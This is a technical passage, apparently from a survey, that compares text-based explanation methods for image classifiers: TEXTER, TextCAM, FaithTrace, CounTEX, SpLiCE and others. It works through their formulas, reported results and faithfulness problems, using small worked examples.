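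CompAlign, from *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), is meant to limit such distortion. It splits the classifier's final vector into the contributions of the network's components and fits a separate linear map for each, to try to preserve the relative importance of their features. The mapped contributions must still add up to approximately CLIP's image vector, so there is still no obvious way for the result to represent a feature that CLIP ignores.

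Even a property that the mapping preserves needs a phrase that points to it. In *Seeing Is Not Addressing*, Jeon, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in seven VLMs with 23,040 computer-generated pictures of objects that varied in shape, colour and surface pattern. They searched the pictures with a text vector for a property such as "striped". Then they shifted the vector in the direction that separated striped objects from the others in a set of example pictures, and searched again.

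For the version of CLIP that Text-To-Concept uses, the original pattern vectors had an average precision of 0.361 and the shifted vectors 0.830, where 1 means that all the right pictures come first. CLIP's image vectors therefore separated the patterns well, but its text vectors were poorly aligned with them.

Jeon and colleagues also tried to correct the text vectors with linear maps. Averaged over the seven VLMs and all three properties, precision rose from 0.616 to 0.682 with a single shared map and to 0.716 with a separate map for each property. Adding the shift to the separate maps raised it to 0.806. Both kinds of map worsened the results for colour. These experiments used the VLMs' own image vectors and simple rendered objects, so the figures may not apply to aligned classifiers and photographs. But Text-To-Concept uses the same CLIP text vectors, and a pattern word whose vector points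 in the wrong direction will give a wrong reading of h(z) as well.

### Predicting the classifier's weights from class names

Sammani and Deligiannis's mapping avoids CLIP's image space by starting from the classification head, whose weight vectors already act as labels within the classifier's space. Similar classes tend to have similar weights. In a plot of ResNet-50's weight vectors, sharks and rays form one cluster and freshwater fish another. If a network could learn to turn the name "tench" into the tench's weight vector, it might also turn other text into vectors of the same kind.

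1. Put each class name into a prompt, such as "an image of a tench".
2. Embed the prompt with a sentence encoder, which gives a vector s_c.
3. Train a small two-layer network to turn s_c into a vector ŵ_c that points in the same direction as the class's real weight vector w_c. The loss is the sum of 1 − cos(ŵ_c, w_c) over the classes.
4. Send any new phrase through the same encoder and network, and compare the result with z by cosine.

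ImageNet provides 1,000 pairs of class names and weight vectors. Training uses no images and takes about ten seconds on a graphics card. Sammani and Deligiannis deliberately chose a text encoder that does not also encode images, so the mapping itself can't carry over how CLIP represents images. Yamauchi and colleagues, however, describe the text encoder as CLIP's.

They defend this direction as more faithful to the classifier. The classifier's output depends on both z and its weights, and they argue that aligning a new text encoder with z would replace those weights and change the output. Learning to predict the weights should preserve the output. Like the aligner, their network gives each phrase a direction in the classifier's space, but it learns the directions from the head that makes the classifier's decisions.

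A thousand examples are very few for learning vectors of 2,048 numbers. Sammani and Deligiannis call this problem ill-posed because many different networks would fit the examples but give different outputs for a new phrase.

To see how well their network generalises, they trained it on 900 classes and used it to predict weight vectors for the other 100. They then classified pictures with the predicted vectors. These are the percentages of pictures for which the right class came first:

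| Classifier | 900 training classes, all 1,000 compete | 100 held-out classes, all 1,000 compete | 100 held-out classes, only those 100 compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.77 | 33.28 | 50.88 |
| ViT-B/16 (swag) | 85.47 | 9.18 | 58.20 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 87.57 | 10.84 | 54.10 |

The two lower rows show vision transformers. Of the 38 classifiers Sammani and Deligiannis tested, ResNet-50 had the best held-out result, at 33.28%, and the worst result was 2.22%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

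Most of the difference between ResNet-50 and the transformers disappears when only the 100 held-out classes are candidates. The transformers' low scores must therefore come largely from a bias towards the training classes. For BEiT-L/16, the network reproduces the training weights almost perfectly, but its vectors for new classes are only approximate. A picture of a fish from a held-out class then matches the accurate vector of a training fish class better than the rough vector of its own class. The right class is still among the top five for 51.52% of BEiT-L/16's held-out pictures.

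The training method also affects the comparison. With the cosine loss alone, ResNet-50 reached only 5.86% on the held-out classes. Randomly dropping parts of the text vector during training raised this to 17.24%, and a learned rescaling of the output raised it to 33.28%. BEiT-L/16 did not use the rescaling, which Sammani and Deligiannis found slightly harmful for some classifiers.

For ResNet-50, this better generalisation comes with a looser fit to the original head. The predicted vectors correctly classify 66.77% of the images from the training classes, whereas Sammani and colleagues report 76.13% accuracy for the original network over all 1,000 classes. Some of that drop comes from competition with the held-out classes, but predicting the weights evidently doesn't preserve the classifier's output exactly.

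### Phrases that are not class names

When a method ranks phrases from a pool, the phrases compete only with each other, so the bias towards training classes matters less. The figures of 50% to 58% are therefore more relevant than those near 10%, but they still concern the names of things, in the prompt used to train the network. A phrase such as "bright red glow" is a different kind of text, and the classifier has no weight vector for it, so the network's prediction can't be checked against a correct one.

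The closest published test is probably on texture photographs, sorted into 47 categories with names such as "banded" and "braided". Without further training, the networks for ResNet-50 and BEiT-L/16 identified the right texture for 14.36% and 20.27% of the photographs, compared with about 2% for guessing and 41.7% for CLIP. On photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the two networks scored 10.76% and 19.18%. BEiT-L/16 did better on both tests, where none of the categories had been in training and so there was no bias towards familiar classes. Its low score on the held-out ImageNet classes therefore doesn't show that it handles arbitrary phrases worse than ResNet-50. Both handle them poorly, at least when the top-ranked phrase has to be right.

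Readers could easily mistake errors of this kind for discoveries about the classifier. For a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, the highest-scoring phrase for BEiT-L/16 was "10 legs", with more than twice the score of the next phrase. Sammani and Deligiannis explain that the model divides the picture into patches and that the patches with fins resemble legs. This is possible, but they don't test it, and a network that often misplaces new phrases could produce the same result by accident. One could test the explanation by covering the fins and checking whether the score for "10 legs" falls and whether the classifier still predicts a tench.

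The choice of text encoder can also favour phrases that merely suit the predicted class. When the classifier labels a picture "volcano", z usually points more towards the "volcano" weight vector than towards most others. A sentence encoder places "lava" near "volcano" because the words are related, and the small network will probably keep them close. "Lava" can then score well for almost any picture with that label.

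This weakens the explanation for why a classifier mistook a turtle for a volcano. The explanation mentions a red glow, fire and lava flows. A picture of a turtle is unlikely to show fire or lava, and the glow may have come from either the picture or the word "volcano". Sammani and Deligiannis report a similar association for a pill bottle, where jars in the background led to a mention of caffeine and garlic powder. They think this happened because these words are close in the embedding space. The second route therefore doesn't depend on how CLIP represents pictures, but its explanations may reflect how a sentence encoder represents language.

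### Matching the classifier's own probabilities

Moayeri and colleagues had suggested another way to keep the head in the explanation. Their idea was to look for an aligner that reproduces the classifier's existing head when combined with the text vectors of the class names. They thought this might preserve the model's behaviour more faithfully and would require no images, but left it for future work.

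TextUnlock, the method from Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, has a similar aim but uses images. It uses a small network to map z into a sentence encoder's space, then compares the result with the prompts for all 1,000 class names. The network learns, without labels, to make these comparisons reproduce the classifier's probabilities, including those for wrong classes. Accuracy falls by about 0.2 percentage points on average. For ResNet-50, it falls from 76.13% to 75.80%, which is much closer to the original accuracy than the text-to-weights network gets.

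Sammani and colleagues say this preserves the classifier's reasoning process. It does preserve the outputs, which resolves their objection to Text-To-Concept. But the training only determines where a picture lies in relation to the class names. The sentence encoder determines which other phrases are nearby, and its associations can be badly wrong. For the duck called a drake, the top phrases included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the encoder associates "drake" more strongly with the musician than with the bird. The researchers note that such phrases contribute only about 0.01% of the class score and that a pool of phrases written for ImageNet largely avoids them. Subtler associations, such as volcanoes with lava, would remain and be harder to notice.

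Training on class names can also remove information. Moayeri and colleagues tried a simpler version, an affine map into CLIP's space trained with the correct labels. It was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary aligner on tasks related to ImageNet, but about 11 points less accurate on others, such as recognising textures, colours and hair. They consider this loss a drawback, and it is one for describing pictures. It might improve explanations, though, since they should leave out properties that don't affect the classifier.

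The benefit is limited, though, because the map must keep whatever matters to any of the 1,000 classes. For example, ImageNet has a "pillow" class, so the map must keep information about the cushions in the cat photograph to reproduce the classifier's probability for "pillow", even if the cushions played no part in the prediction "cat".

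## Choosing the statements that moved the decision

Text-To-Concept compares phrases with everything in z, including features that barely affect the prediction. TEXTER and TextCAM first identify which features contributed to the class logit, then match phrases only with those. FaithTrace and CounTEX treat each phrase as a direction and calculate how moving z in that direction would change the prediction. These approaches can pick different phrases for the same image even when every calculation is exact.

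### Six neurons and a synthetic picture

To explain the prediction c, TEXTER takes five steps:

1. It calculates how much each neuron, meaning each coordinate of z, contributed to the logit of c. For this it uses integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from a baseline vector z′ to z and averages the gradient of the logit on the way:

   s_j = (z_j − z′_j) × (average of ∂g_c/∂z_j between z′ and z)

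Yamauchi and colleagues set the baseline to zero and take 100 steps. The method keeps the six neurons with the highest scores and builds a "concept image" by feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until it strongly activates chosen neurons. Here it maximises the sum of the six activations. To keep the image fairly natural, the procedure fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and changes only how the frequencies line up. The method then cuts six random patches from around the middle of the concept image, because images made this way tend to repeat a pattern, and passes each patch through the classifier's encoder and the affine aligner. Finally, it averages each phrase's cosine similarity over the six patches and returns the phrases with the highest averages.

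With a linear head, the first step is exact and needs no averaging. The gradient is w_c everywhere, so with a zero baseline the score of neuron j is w_cj z_j, the neuron's term in the sum that makes up the logit. A user could therefore check what share of the logit the six neurons contribute. If they contributed only a tenth, even a perfect description of them would leave most of the decision unexplained.

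The later steps are less exact. Once TEXTER has chosen the neurons, it makes the concept image without using the photograph, so two cat pictures with the same six chosen neurons get the same concept image, apart from random variation. The sum in step 3 also doesn't account for how much each neuron contributed, and one very active neuron can make up for others that are barely active.

"Whisker spots" therefore describes what activates those neurons most, which may not be what activated them in this photograph. If one of them responds to any row of small dark dots, a dotted cushion could have activated it, even if the concept image suggests whiskers.

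The FaithTrace paper, by the same three researchers, makes the related criticism that a concept image may contain elements that were not directly involved in the decision. The aligner learned from photographs, so it may also be less reliable on synthetic images.

### Checking the concept image

For vision transformers, TEXTER also needs a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns z into a much longer vector of mostly zeros and then rebuilds z from it. Each unit of the longer vector is meant to respond to one recognisable property, whereas a single coordinate of z often mixes several.

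TEXTER's autoencoder has eight times as many units as z has coordinates, and for each picture it keeps only the 10% with the largest activations. For ResNet-50, this leaves about 1,640 of 16,384 units active, from which TEXTER again selects six. A unit's contribution to the logit is its activation times w_c · d_j, where d_j is the vector the unit adds to the rebuilt z. These contributions add up to the logit of the rebuilt z, which is close but not identical to the classifier's actual logit.

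Yamauchi and colleagues ran the concept images for 1,000 ImageNet pictures through the classifier. The first two columns show how often the concept image got the same label as the original picture. The last column shows the average cosine similarity between the two images' full sets of class logits, with the autoencoder in use.

| Classifier | Same label, no autoencoder | Same label, with autoencoder | Logit similarity |
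|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% | 0.70 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% | 0.63 |
| ViT | 11% | 99% | 0.44 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% | 0.61 |

The last two rows are transformers, and DINO is a method for training an encoder without labels. For both transformers, concept images nearly always get the right label with the autoencoder and almost never do without it. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to the mixed features of transformer neurons.

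They also call the losses for the convolutional networks small. This is hard to accept for DINO ResNet-50, where more than half of the concept images get a different label. They advise treating low validity as a warning sign, and a user could do this for each picture by discarding any explanation whose concept image gets a different label.

Even 99% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because TEXTER chose those units for raising the logit of c and then built an image to activate them as strongly as possible. Such an image will often get the label c even if it shares nothing with the original picture except the class. Without the autoencoder, ResNet-18 assigned higher confidence on average to the concept images than to the real ones.

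The logit similarity is also inconclusive. The ViT's value of 0.44 means its concept images score quite differently from the originals across the 1,000 classes. Some difference is desirable, since a concept image for "cat" should lose the cushions, which lowers the score for "pillow". But a low similarity could come from losing either irrelevant or relevant features. A more direct test would be to remove the six units' contributions from the original z and see whether the prediction changes, which takes one subtraction when the head is linear.

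TEXTER can give different explanations for different classifiers. For one goldfish picture, it returned phrases such as "bright orange coloration" for the two ordinary ResNets and "glass aquarium" for DINO ViT-S/8. Yamauchi and colleagues infer from several such cases that transformers rely more on context. Noise in the concept images could also produce these differences, so the inference should be tested on the classifiers themselves, for example by replacing the aquarium with another background.

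### Giving every channel a meaning

TextCAM also starts from contributions, but it uses all the features and needs no synthetic image. It builds on class activation maps, a family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of a network outputs a set of channels, each of which is a small grid A_j showing where in the picture one feature occurs. A class activation map adds these grids together, weighted by their importance for the class:

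V_c = Σ_j w_cj A_j

In the original version, the weights are those of the linear head. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, keep the weights but replace each grid with a direction in CLIP's space:

1. For each channel, they find the 100 reference pictures that activate it most and the 100 that activate it least.
2. They embed these pictures with CLIP and find the direction p_j that best separates the two groups, using linear discriminant analysis. This favours a direction along which the groups lie far apart and each group varies little.
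3. For the picture they want to explain, they add up the directions, weighted by importance and by the channel's average activation a_j:

   T_c = Σ_j w_cj a_j p_j

4. They look for a few phrases whose CLIP vectors add up to approximately T_c.

With the original weights, w_cj a_j is exactly the channel's contribution to the logit. T_c therefore combines the meanings of all the channels in proportion to what each contributed in this picture. For the last step, they put the phrase vectors into a matrix E and choose non-negative phrase weights ω that minimise

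½‖T_c − Eω‖² + α‖ω‖₁ + β ωᵀGω

where G contains the similarities between different phrases. The second term keeps the number of phrases small, and the third penalises phrases that mean nearly the same thing. By default, TextCAM reports five phrases.

Zhao, Li and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained to use a known property. They rendered pictures of red or blue cubes and balls and trained two linear heads on the same frozen encoder, one to recognise shape and the other colour. Every colour appeared equally often with every shape, so using the wrong property would not help either head. TextCAM then picked one of six words for each head on 100 new pictures.

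The method picked the correct shape for the shape head and the correct colour for the colour head every time, even when the pictures also contained yellow cylinders. In the two pictures shown, the heatmaps for the two heads are nearly identical. Text-To-Concept's aligner would fail this test because it would give both heads the same ranking. This is good evidence that including the head's weights makes the text depend on the decision. The task is much easier than explaining a bird photograph, though, because it uses only six words and simple rendered objects.

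A second experiment provides less evidence about TextCAM. The researchers trained a shape classifier on pictures in which 90% of the objects of each shape had the same colour. When they set 175 of its 2,048 features to zero, accuracy on pictures with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%, so the classifier had evidently relied on colour. But they had identified those features with a separate classifier trained on colour labels, not with TextCAM. TextCAM's phrases also shifted from colour to shape afterwards, which follows largely from the formula, since a channel with no activation adds nothing to T_c.

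The directions p_j are probably the weakest part of the method on photographs, because they can mix properties that usually occur together, such as ducks and water. The affine aligner has the same problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues report that the importance weights are less stable for some transformers.

### Sensitivity to a direction

The second approach goes back to TCAV, the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It represents a concept such as "striped" by a vector v in the classifier's feature space and measures how fast the class logit rises when the features move along v:

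S = lim_{ε→0} [g_c(z + εv) − g_c(z)] / ε = ∇g_c(z) · v

This is the directional derivative of the logit along v. TCAV gets v by training a linear classifier to separate example pictures of striped things from other pictures and taking the vector perpendicular to its boundary.

A concept's vector depends heavily on the choice of example pictures. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, drew two random sets of 30 pictures for "stripe" and found a cosine similarity of only 0.73 between the resulting vectors. Examples can also introduce a second concept, as with "green", where most pictures people would collect contain grass.

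*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) replaces the example pictures with text. It trains one linear map from CLIP's space to the classifier's and another back, and penalises any change in a vector after a round trip. The first map turns the CLIP vector of a phrase into v, so a user can test a new phrase immediately.

They also point out that with a linear head, the gradient is w_c for every picture, so S = w_c · v and no picture is needed. In practice, they gave the network an array of zeros as input. The resulting list of phrases describes the class and is the same for every picture in it.

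This also affects the usual TCAV score, which *E-TCAV* (2026) defines as the share of a class's pictures with a positive derivative. For a fixed vector just before a linear head, that share can only be 0 or 1. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that TCAV cannot measure a concept's effect on a single picture. It proposes moving the features by a finite amount and running the remaining layers, which helps only if those layers are non-linear.

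A list for the whole class is still useful for finding faults that training introduced. Nicolson and colleagues took a chest X-ray dataset and removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. A classifier trained on the rest could recognise collapsed lungs by the devices. Of the 50 sentences to which its "collapsed lung" logit was most sensitive, 44 mentioned a device, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full dataset.

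TextCAVs came third in a competition to find faults planted in ImageNet classifiers. It ranked phrases by how much sensitivity to them differed between the altered classifier and a clean one (*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*, 2024). An auditor will rarely have a clean classifier for comparison.

For an ordinary ResNet-50, the top phrases for "bullfrog" included "green frog", "boreal toad" and "snapping turtle". Animal names were available because the candidate phrases included broader categories and things often seen near each class. But the bullfrog logit can hardly depend on the presence of a turtle, so high sensitivity to a phrase may mean only that the phrase is close in meaning to the class.

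### FaithTrace's direction and score

FaithTrace calculates a new direction for each picture. The aligned features are h = Wz + b, and the matching score is s = ĥ · t̂, where ĥ and t̂ are h and the phrase's CLIP vector, each scaled to length 1. The direction v_t is the gradient of s with respect to z, so moving the features z along it raises the score fastest.

Since s = (t̂ · h)/‖h‖, the quotient rule gives its gradient with respect to h as (t̂ − sĥ)/‖h‖. The chain rule then adds the transpose of W:

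v_t = Wᵀ(t̂ − sĥ) / ‖h‖

Subtracting sĥ removes the part of the phrase vector that points the same way as h. That part cannot improve the match, because making h longer doesn't change its angle to the phrase.

For a small step ε along v_t, scaled to length 1, the phrase's influence is approximately ε times the directional derivative of the class logit. With a linear head it is exactly that, and the derivative is

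w_c · v_t / ‖v_t‖

The FaithTrace paper calls this quantity the directional score. FaithTrace ranks the 130 phrases by it and returns the highest.

In the paper's main example, a classifier correctly labels a brambling, a kind of finch, in a picture with seeds on the ground. Text-To-Concept and TEXTER return phrases such as "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", which could describe many birds. FaithTrace returns "orange mottled plumage", which distinguishes a brambling from most of those birds.

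The paper also tries to show what the directions mean by moving z far along v_t and using feature visualisation to create an image with the resulting features. For "vibrant blue plumage" the image shows more blue and more feather-like structure, and for "perched on rock" it shows rock-like textures. These examples suggest that the directions have roughly the right meaning. However, the target still includes the features of the original picture, which may already have shown blue feathers or rock. A phrase for something absent from the picture would be a harder test.

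### How little the picture matters

The formula shows that FaithTrace's score depends only weakly on the picture when the head is linear. Let q = Ww_c, which is the class's weight vector carried into CLIP's space. Then

w_c · v_t = [q · t̂ − s(q · ĥ)] / ‖h‖

The first term, q · t̂, depends on the class and the phrase but not on the picture. The factor q · ĥ depends on the picture but is the same for every phrase, so it can change the phrases' order only through differences in s. CLIP's matching scores differ little within a pool, as the comparison of random and top-ranked phrases showed. Dividing by ‖v_t‖ also makes the result depend on the picture, but only through the same small term sĥ.

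A given set of phrases should therefore rank in a similar order for most pictures of a class, much as in TextCAVs. One could check this by ranking the same phrases for a hundred pictures of bramblings and comparing the lists.

The minus sign is also surprising in a score meant to choose reasons for a prediction. For the predicted class, q · ĥ is probably positive, because the picture's features favour that class. If so, the second term lowers the score of phrases that match the picture well. This makes sense for a measure of what would raise the logit further, since strengthening a feature the picture already shows clearly would raise it less.

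The explanations still tend to fit the picture, partly because the pool includes phrases written for that picture. But most phrases in the pool describe the class in general, and some of them will mention things the picture doesn't show.

For the jay labelled as a little blue heron, "wetland habitat" had a directional score of 0.059, while the phrases from Text-To-Concept and TEXTER both scored about −0.01. This supports the claim that the heron logit rises as the features move towards wetlands. But the same phrase would probably score nearly as well for a jay on a lawn, so the score does not show that the background of this photograph caused the mistake. The paper similarly relies on a phrase's scores when it calls a glass aquarium the actual driver of a "goldfish" prediction.

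### Plumage, seeds and an absent cue

A constructed example with three features shows how far the criteria can diverge. The image has features z = (1, 3, 0), where the coordinates measure orange plumage, seeds and a forked tail, which is absent from the picture. The brambling weights are w = (2, 0.1, 2.5), so plumage matters, seeds hardly matter, and a forked tail would matter most. The aligner is the identity, so h = z, and each phrase's vector points along its own coordinate.

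The logit is 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 2.5 × 0 = 2.3, and the three criteria give these scores:

| Phrase | Matching score | Contribution | Directional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange plumage | 0.32 | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| Seeds | 0.95 | 0.3 | −1.87 |
| Forked tail (absent) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Matching picks the seeds because they make up most of z. The length of z is √10 ≈ 3.16, so the seeds' matching score is 3/3.16 ≈ 0.95. Contribution picks the plumage, which supplies 2.0 of the total 2.3. The directional score picks the forked tail. Its matching score is zero, so FaithTrace subtracts nothing and the directional score equals the phrase's weight of 2.5.

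Seeds get a negative score even though their weight is positive and adding seeds alone would raise the logit by 0.1 per unit. This happens because FaithTrace moves z in the direction that improves the match with "seeds" fastest, which here is proportional to (−0.3, 0.1, 0). Moving in that direction mainly reduces the plumage, which lowers the logit. Plumage and seeds get exactly opposite scores because the picture contains nothing else, so turning towards one means turning away from the other. The effect would be weaker with hundreds of dimensions, but a negative directional score still doesn't show that the named property counts against the class.

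All three answers are correct. Matching describes what is in the picture, contribution describes what makes up the current logit, and the directional score describes what would increase it. Someone who asks why the classifier predicted "brambling" wants the contribution. If they get the forked tail instead, they will look for it in the picture and either fail to find it or convince themselves they see it.

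A feature's contribution also depends on the choice of baseline it is measured against. TEXTER's baseline is zero, so an absent feature contributes nothing. If the baseline were an average picture with features (0.5, 1, 0.5), the contributions would be 1.0 for plumage, 0.2 for seeds and −1.25 for the missing tail. The missing tail would have the largest effect, and it would count against "brambling". Comparing with an average picture is a natural way to explain why this bird scored higher or lower than others, but it requires phrases for missing things, which the usual pools lack.

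### Turning one class into another

An absent cue can be exactly the right answer when the question is what would change the prediction. CounTEX, the method from Kim and colleagues, asks this directly. The user names a target class, and CounTEX calculates how much of each concept to add or remove for the classifier to predict it:

1. For each concept, it subtracts the CLIP vector of "a photo of object" from that of a prompt such as "a photo of striped object". The difference, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction u_i. Whatever the two prompts have in common largely cancels out.
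2. A small network P carries the classifier's features into CLIP's space, and a second network R carries vectors back.
3. CounTEX adds a weighted sum of concept directions in CLIP's space and runs the result through the classifier's head:

   g(R(P(z) + Σ_i r_i u_i))

4. It adjusts the weights r_i until the prediction becomes the target class, with penalties for using many concepts and for moving far from the original picture.

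The final weights are the explanation. A positive weight means the picture needs more of the concept, and a negative weight means it needs less. Unlike FaithTrace, CounTEX takes a step of finite size and chooses all the concepts together, so two related concepts don't each get full credit for the same effect. It also compares two classes, whereas FaithTrace uses only one class's logit. The comparison matters because a phrase can raise the brambling logit but raise another finch's logit even more.

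For an image of a polar bear with "grizzly bear" as the target, "brown" had the largest positive weight and "white" the largest negative one. "Snow" and "iceberg" also had strongly negative weights, which suggests that the classifier used the background. But "monastery" was among the three concepts to add, so the list contains some noise.

Kim and colleagues went further by editing a picture of a hippopotamus that a classifier had labelled a rhinoceros. CounTEX's strongest recommendations were to add "water" and remove "field". Most training pictures of rhinoceroses showed fields, while those of hippopotamuses often showed water. The researchers used an image-editing model to replace the background with water while preserving the animal, and the classifier then labelled the picture a hippopotamus.

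The edit tests the explanation on the classifier's own behaviour, so it is better evidence than a high score in feature space. But it covers only one picture, and the editing model may have changed more than the background. The classifier was also a linear layer on top of CLIP's image encoder, so CounTEX did not need the networks P and R. The edit therefore supports the text directions, but it does not show whether they would still work when mapped to a classifier trained only on images.

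## Composing sentences and word lists from the matches

A ranked list scores each phrase separately. It can include "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression" without showing how much "hair" adds to "hairstyle" or how much the three phrases leave out. Some methods instead look for words whose vectors add up to a vector inside the network, and others have a language model write a sentence.

### An image vector as a sum of words

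Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, write CLIP's vector for a picture as a weighted sum of word vectors:

1. They collect the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of web captions, leaving out near-duplicates.
2. They embed these with CLIP, subtract the average text vector from each, and scale the results to length 1. These are the columns c_i of a matrix C.
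3. They treat the picture's vector in the same way, using the average image vector, and get a vector e. Without this step, the gap between CLIP's images and texts would keep sums of words away from the pictures.
4. They find the non-negative weights ω that minimise

‖Cω − e‖² + 2λ‖ω‖₁

The first term measures how far the sum of words is from the picture, and the second, as in TextCAM, keeps the number of words small. Bhalla and colleagues choose λ so that 5 to 20 words remain.

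At the minimum, c_i · (e − Cω) equals λ for every word with a positive weight and is at most λ for all other words. The vector e − Cω is the remainder, the part of e that the chosen words don't reproduce. A word therefore has to match the remainder, whereas a ranked list scores it against the whole image.

Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.6 with "dog", 0.55 with "puppy" and 0.3 with "grass". "Dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and "grass" has a cosine of 0 with both. A ranked list of two words returns "dog" and "puppy". With λ = 0.2, SpLiCE gives "dog" a weight of 0.4. The cosine left for "puppy" is then 0.55 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.19, which is below λ, so SpLiCE excludes it and gives "grass" a weight of 0.1. The weighted sum of "dog" and "grass" has a cosine of about 0.65 with the picture, so it misses more than half of the squared length of e, a measure that a ranked list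 does not provide.

Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because most words have no opposite. A picture with minus one "tiger" has no clear meaning, and even words with opposites don't have opposite vectors in CLIP. Allowing negative weights improved the fit slightly, but the words then often named things absent from the picture. Like the usual candidate pools, SpLiCE therefore fails to capture missing features.

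To test the sums, Bhalla and colleagues used them in place of CLIP's own vectors to classify pictures by class name. Accuracy stayed close to CLIP's, but the sums were often no closer to the original vectors than sums built from 15,000 random vectors. They believe the missing part is mostly "noise" unrelated to the picture's meaning. But the vocabulary of common words lacked specific names such as "red-breasted merganser", and adding ImageNet's class names raised accuracy significantly, so at least some of the missing part was meaningful.

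An editing experiment gives better evidence that the weights carry the information their words name. On photographs of faces, setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero reduced accuracy at recognising glasses from 88% to 69%, but at recognising gender only from 97% to 96%. However, the edit changed a classifier that used the word weights. It did not change CLIP's original vectors.

SpLiCE describes what CLIP encodes about an image, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also stresses. It does not explain why a classifier chose a label. Consistent with this, participants in a user study by Bhalla and colleagues rated SpLiCE's words significantly higher than those of two other methods for relevance to the image and for informativeness, but the researchers claim no significant difference for relevance to the prediction.

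For a linear classifier that works on e, one could connect the words to the decision. If β is the classifier's weight vector and r = e − Cω is the remainder, then

β · e = Σ_i ω_i (β · c_i) + β · r

Each term of the sum is one word's contribution to the logit, and β · r is the part that no word covers. The penalty shrinks the weights, so they should first be refitted without it. If β · r makes up most of the logit, the words are not a reliable explanation, however well they fit the picture.

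### A classifier's weights as a sum of words

Agarwal and colleagues break down the classifier rather than the image. They train a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors, then use linear regression to approximate its weight vector β as a weighted sum of word vectors. The words are seven pairs of adjectives from ChatGPT that describe general visual properties, such as "round" and "pointed". A positive weight means the word points towards the "malignant" label. This produces one list for the whole task, like the class-level lists from TextCAVs.

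They tried this on two medical tasks:

| | Breast masses in mammograms | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 64.4% | 76.5% |
| Classifier's AUROC | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Top words for "malignant" | asymmetric, large | low contrast, coarse |
| Top words for "benign" | round, symmetric | smooth, round |
| Cosine between β and the sum of words | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Most of the words agree with clinical knowledge. Round breast masses are often harmless, for example, and melanomas tend to have irregular borders. But "asymmetric" counted towards "benign" for skin lesions, although doctors treat asymmetry as a warning sign.

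The last row of the table matters most for explaining the classifier. In a least-squares fit, the squared cosine is the share of β's squared length that the words reproduce, so the fourteen adjectives account for about 1% of it. By comparison, any fourteen independent directions capture on average 14/512, or 2.7%, of a random vector's squared length in 512 dimensions, and 1.8% in 768 dimensions. The word lists may still give the right direction for a few properties, but they don't summarize what the classifier learned. Agarwal and colleagues report the cosines and say that much room remains for finding other features.

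They also tested whether the words could teach people the task. Twelve people without medical training sorted 50 skin lesions, first without help and then with the top three words for each label. Their average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%, though the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.6 to 19.1 points. Eleven people did the same for breast masses, and their accuracy was near chance both times. The skin result suggests that the words describe real differences between melanomas and other lesions, but it does not show that the classifier uses those differences, because a true description would help people even if it came from a textbook.

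The method may be more useful for checking a specific suspicion. Doctors often mark suspicious lesions with ink, so a classifier might learn to recognise the ink instead of the disease. When Agarwal and colleagues added "marker" to the list, it got a weight of 0.11 towards "malignant", about the same as the other top words. Among the tenth of the pictures that matched "marker" most distinctively, 45% were malignant, compared with 32% of the rest. This evidence is a correlation in the data and a weight from a poor fit, although the researchers present it as identifying a shortcut. Removing the ink from some pictures and running the classifier again would be a more direct test. The auditor also has to think of "marker" first, since ChatGPT's adjectives would not have included it.

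This approach needs a classifier that works on a VLM's features. Agarwal and colleagues suggest learning a map for other classifiers, and the affine aligner from Text-To-Concept could be used for this. The aligner would map an ordinary classifier's weights into CLIP's space, where one could fit words to them. However, any part of the weights that the aligner discards would be missing from both the sum and the reported remainder.

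### Labels for attention heads and patches

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) attach text to parts of a network, the attention heads of CLIP's vision transformer, which move information between patches of the picture. Each head adds a vector to CLIP's final image vector, and the head's vector can be compared directly with text.

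The TextSpan algorithm collects an attention head's vectors over many images and finds the text direction along which they vary most. It then removes that direction from the data and searches again, so each new text accounts for variation that the earlier ones did not. SpLiCE's remainder has the same effect.

The resulting lists vary in quality. One head's texts include "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends", which suggests that the head responds to the number of things in a picture. Another head's texts include "An image of a Preschool Teacher", "Urban nostalgia" and "A photo with the letter K", which have no obvious common theme.

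*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates the last step by giving ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples and asking it to name the common property of each remaining list. This saves work but is risky, because a language model can probably find a theme in almost any list. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* uses the CompAlign maps to extend the approach to transformers without a text encoder.

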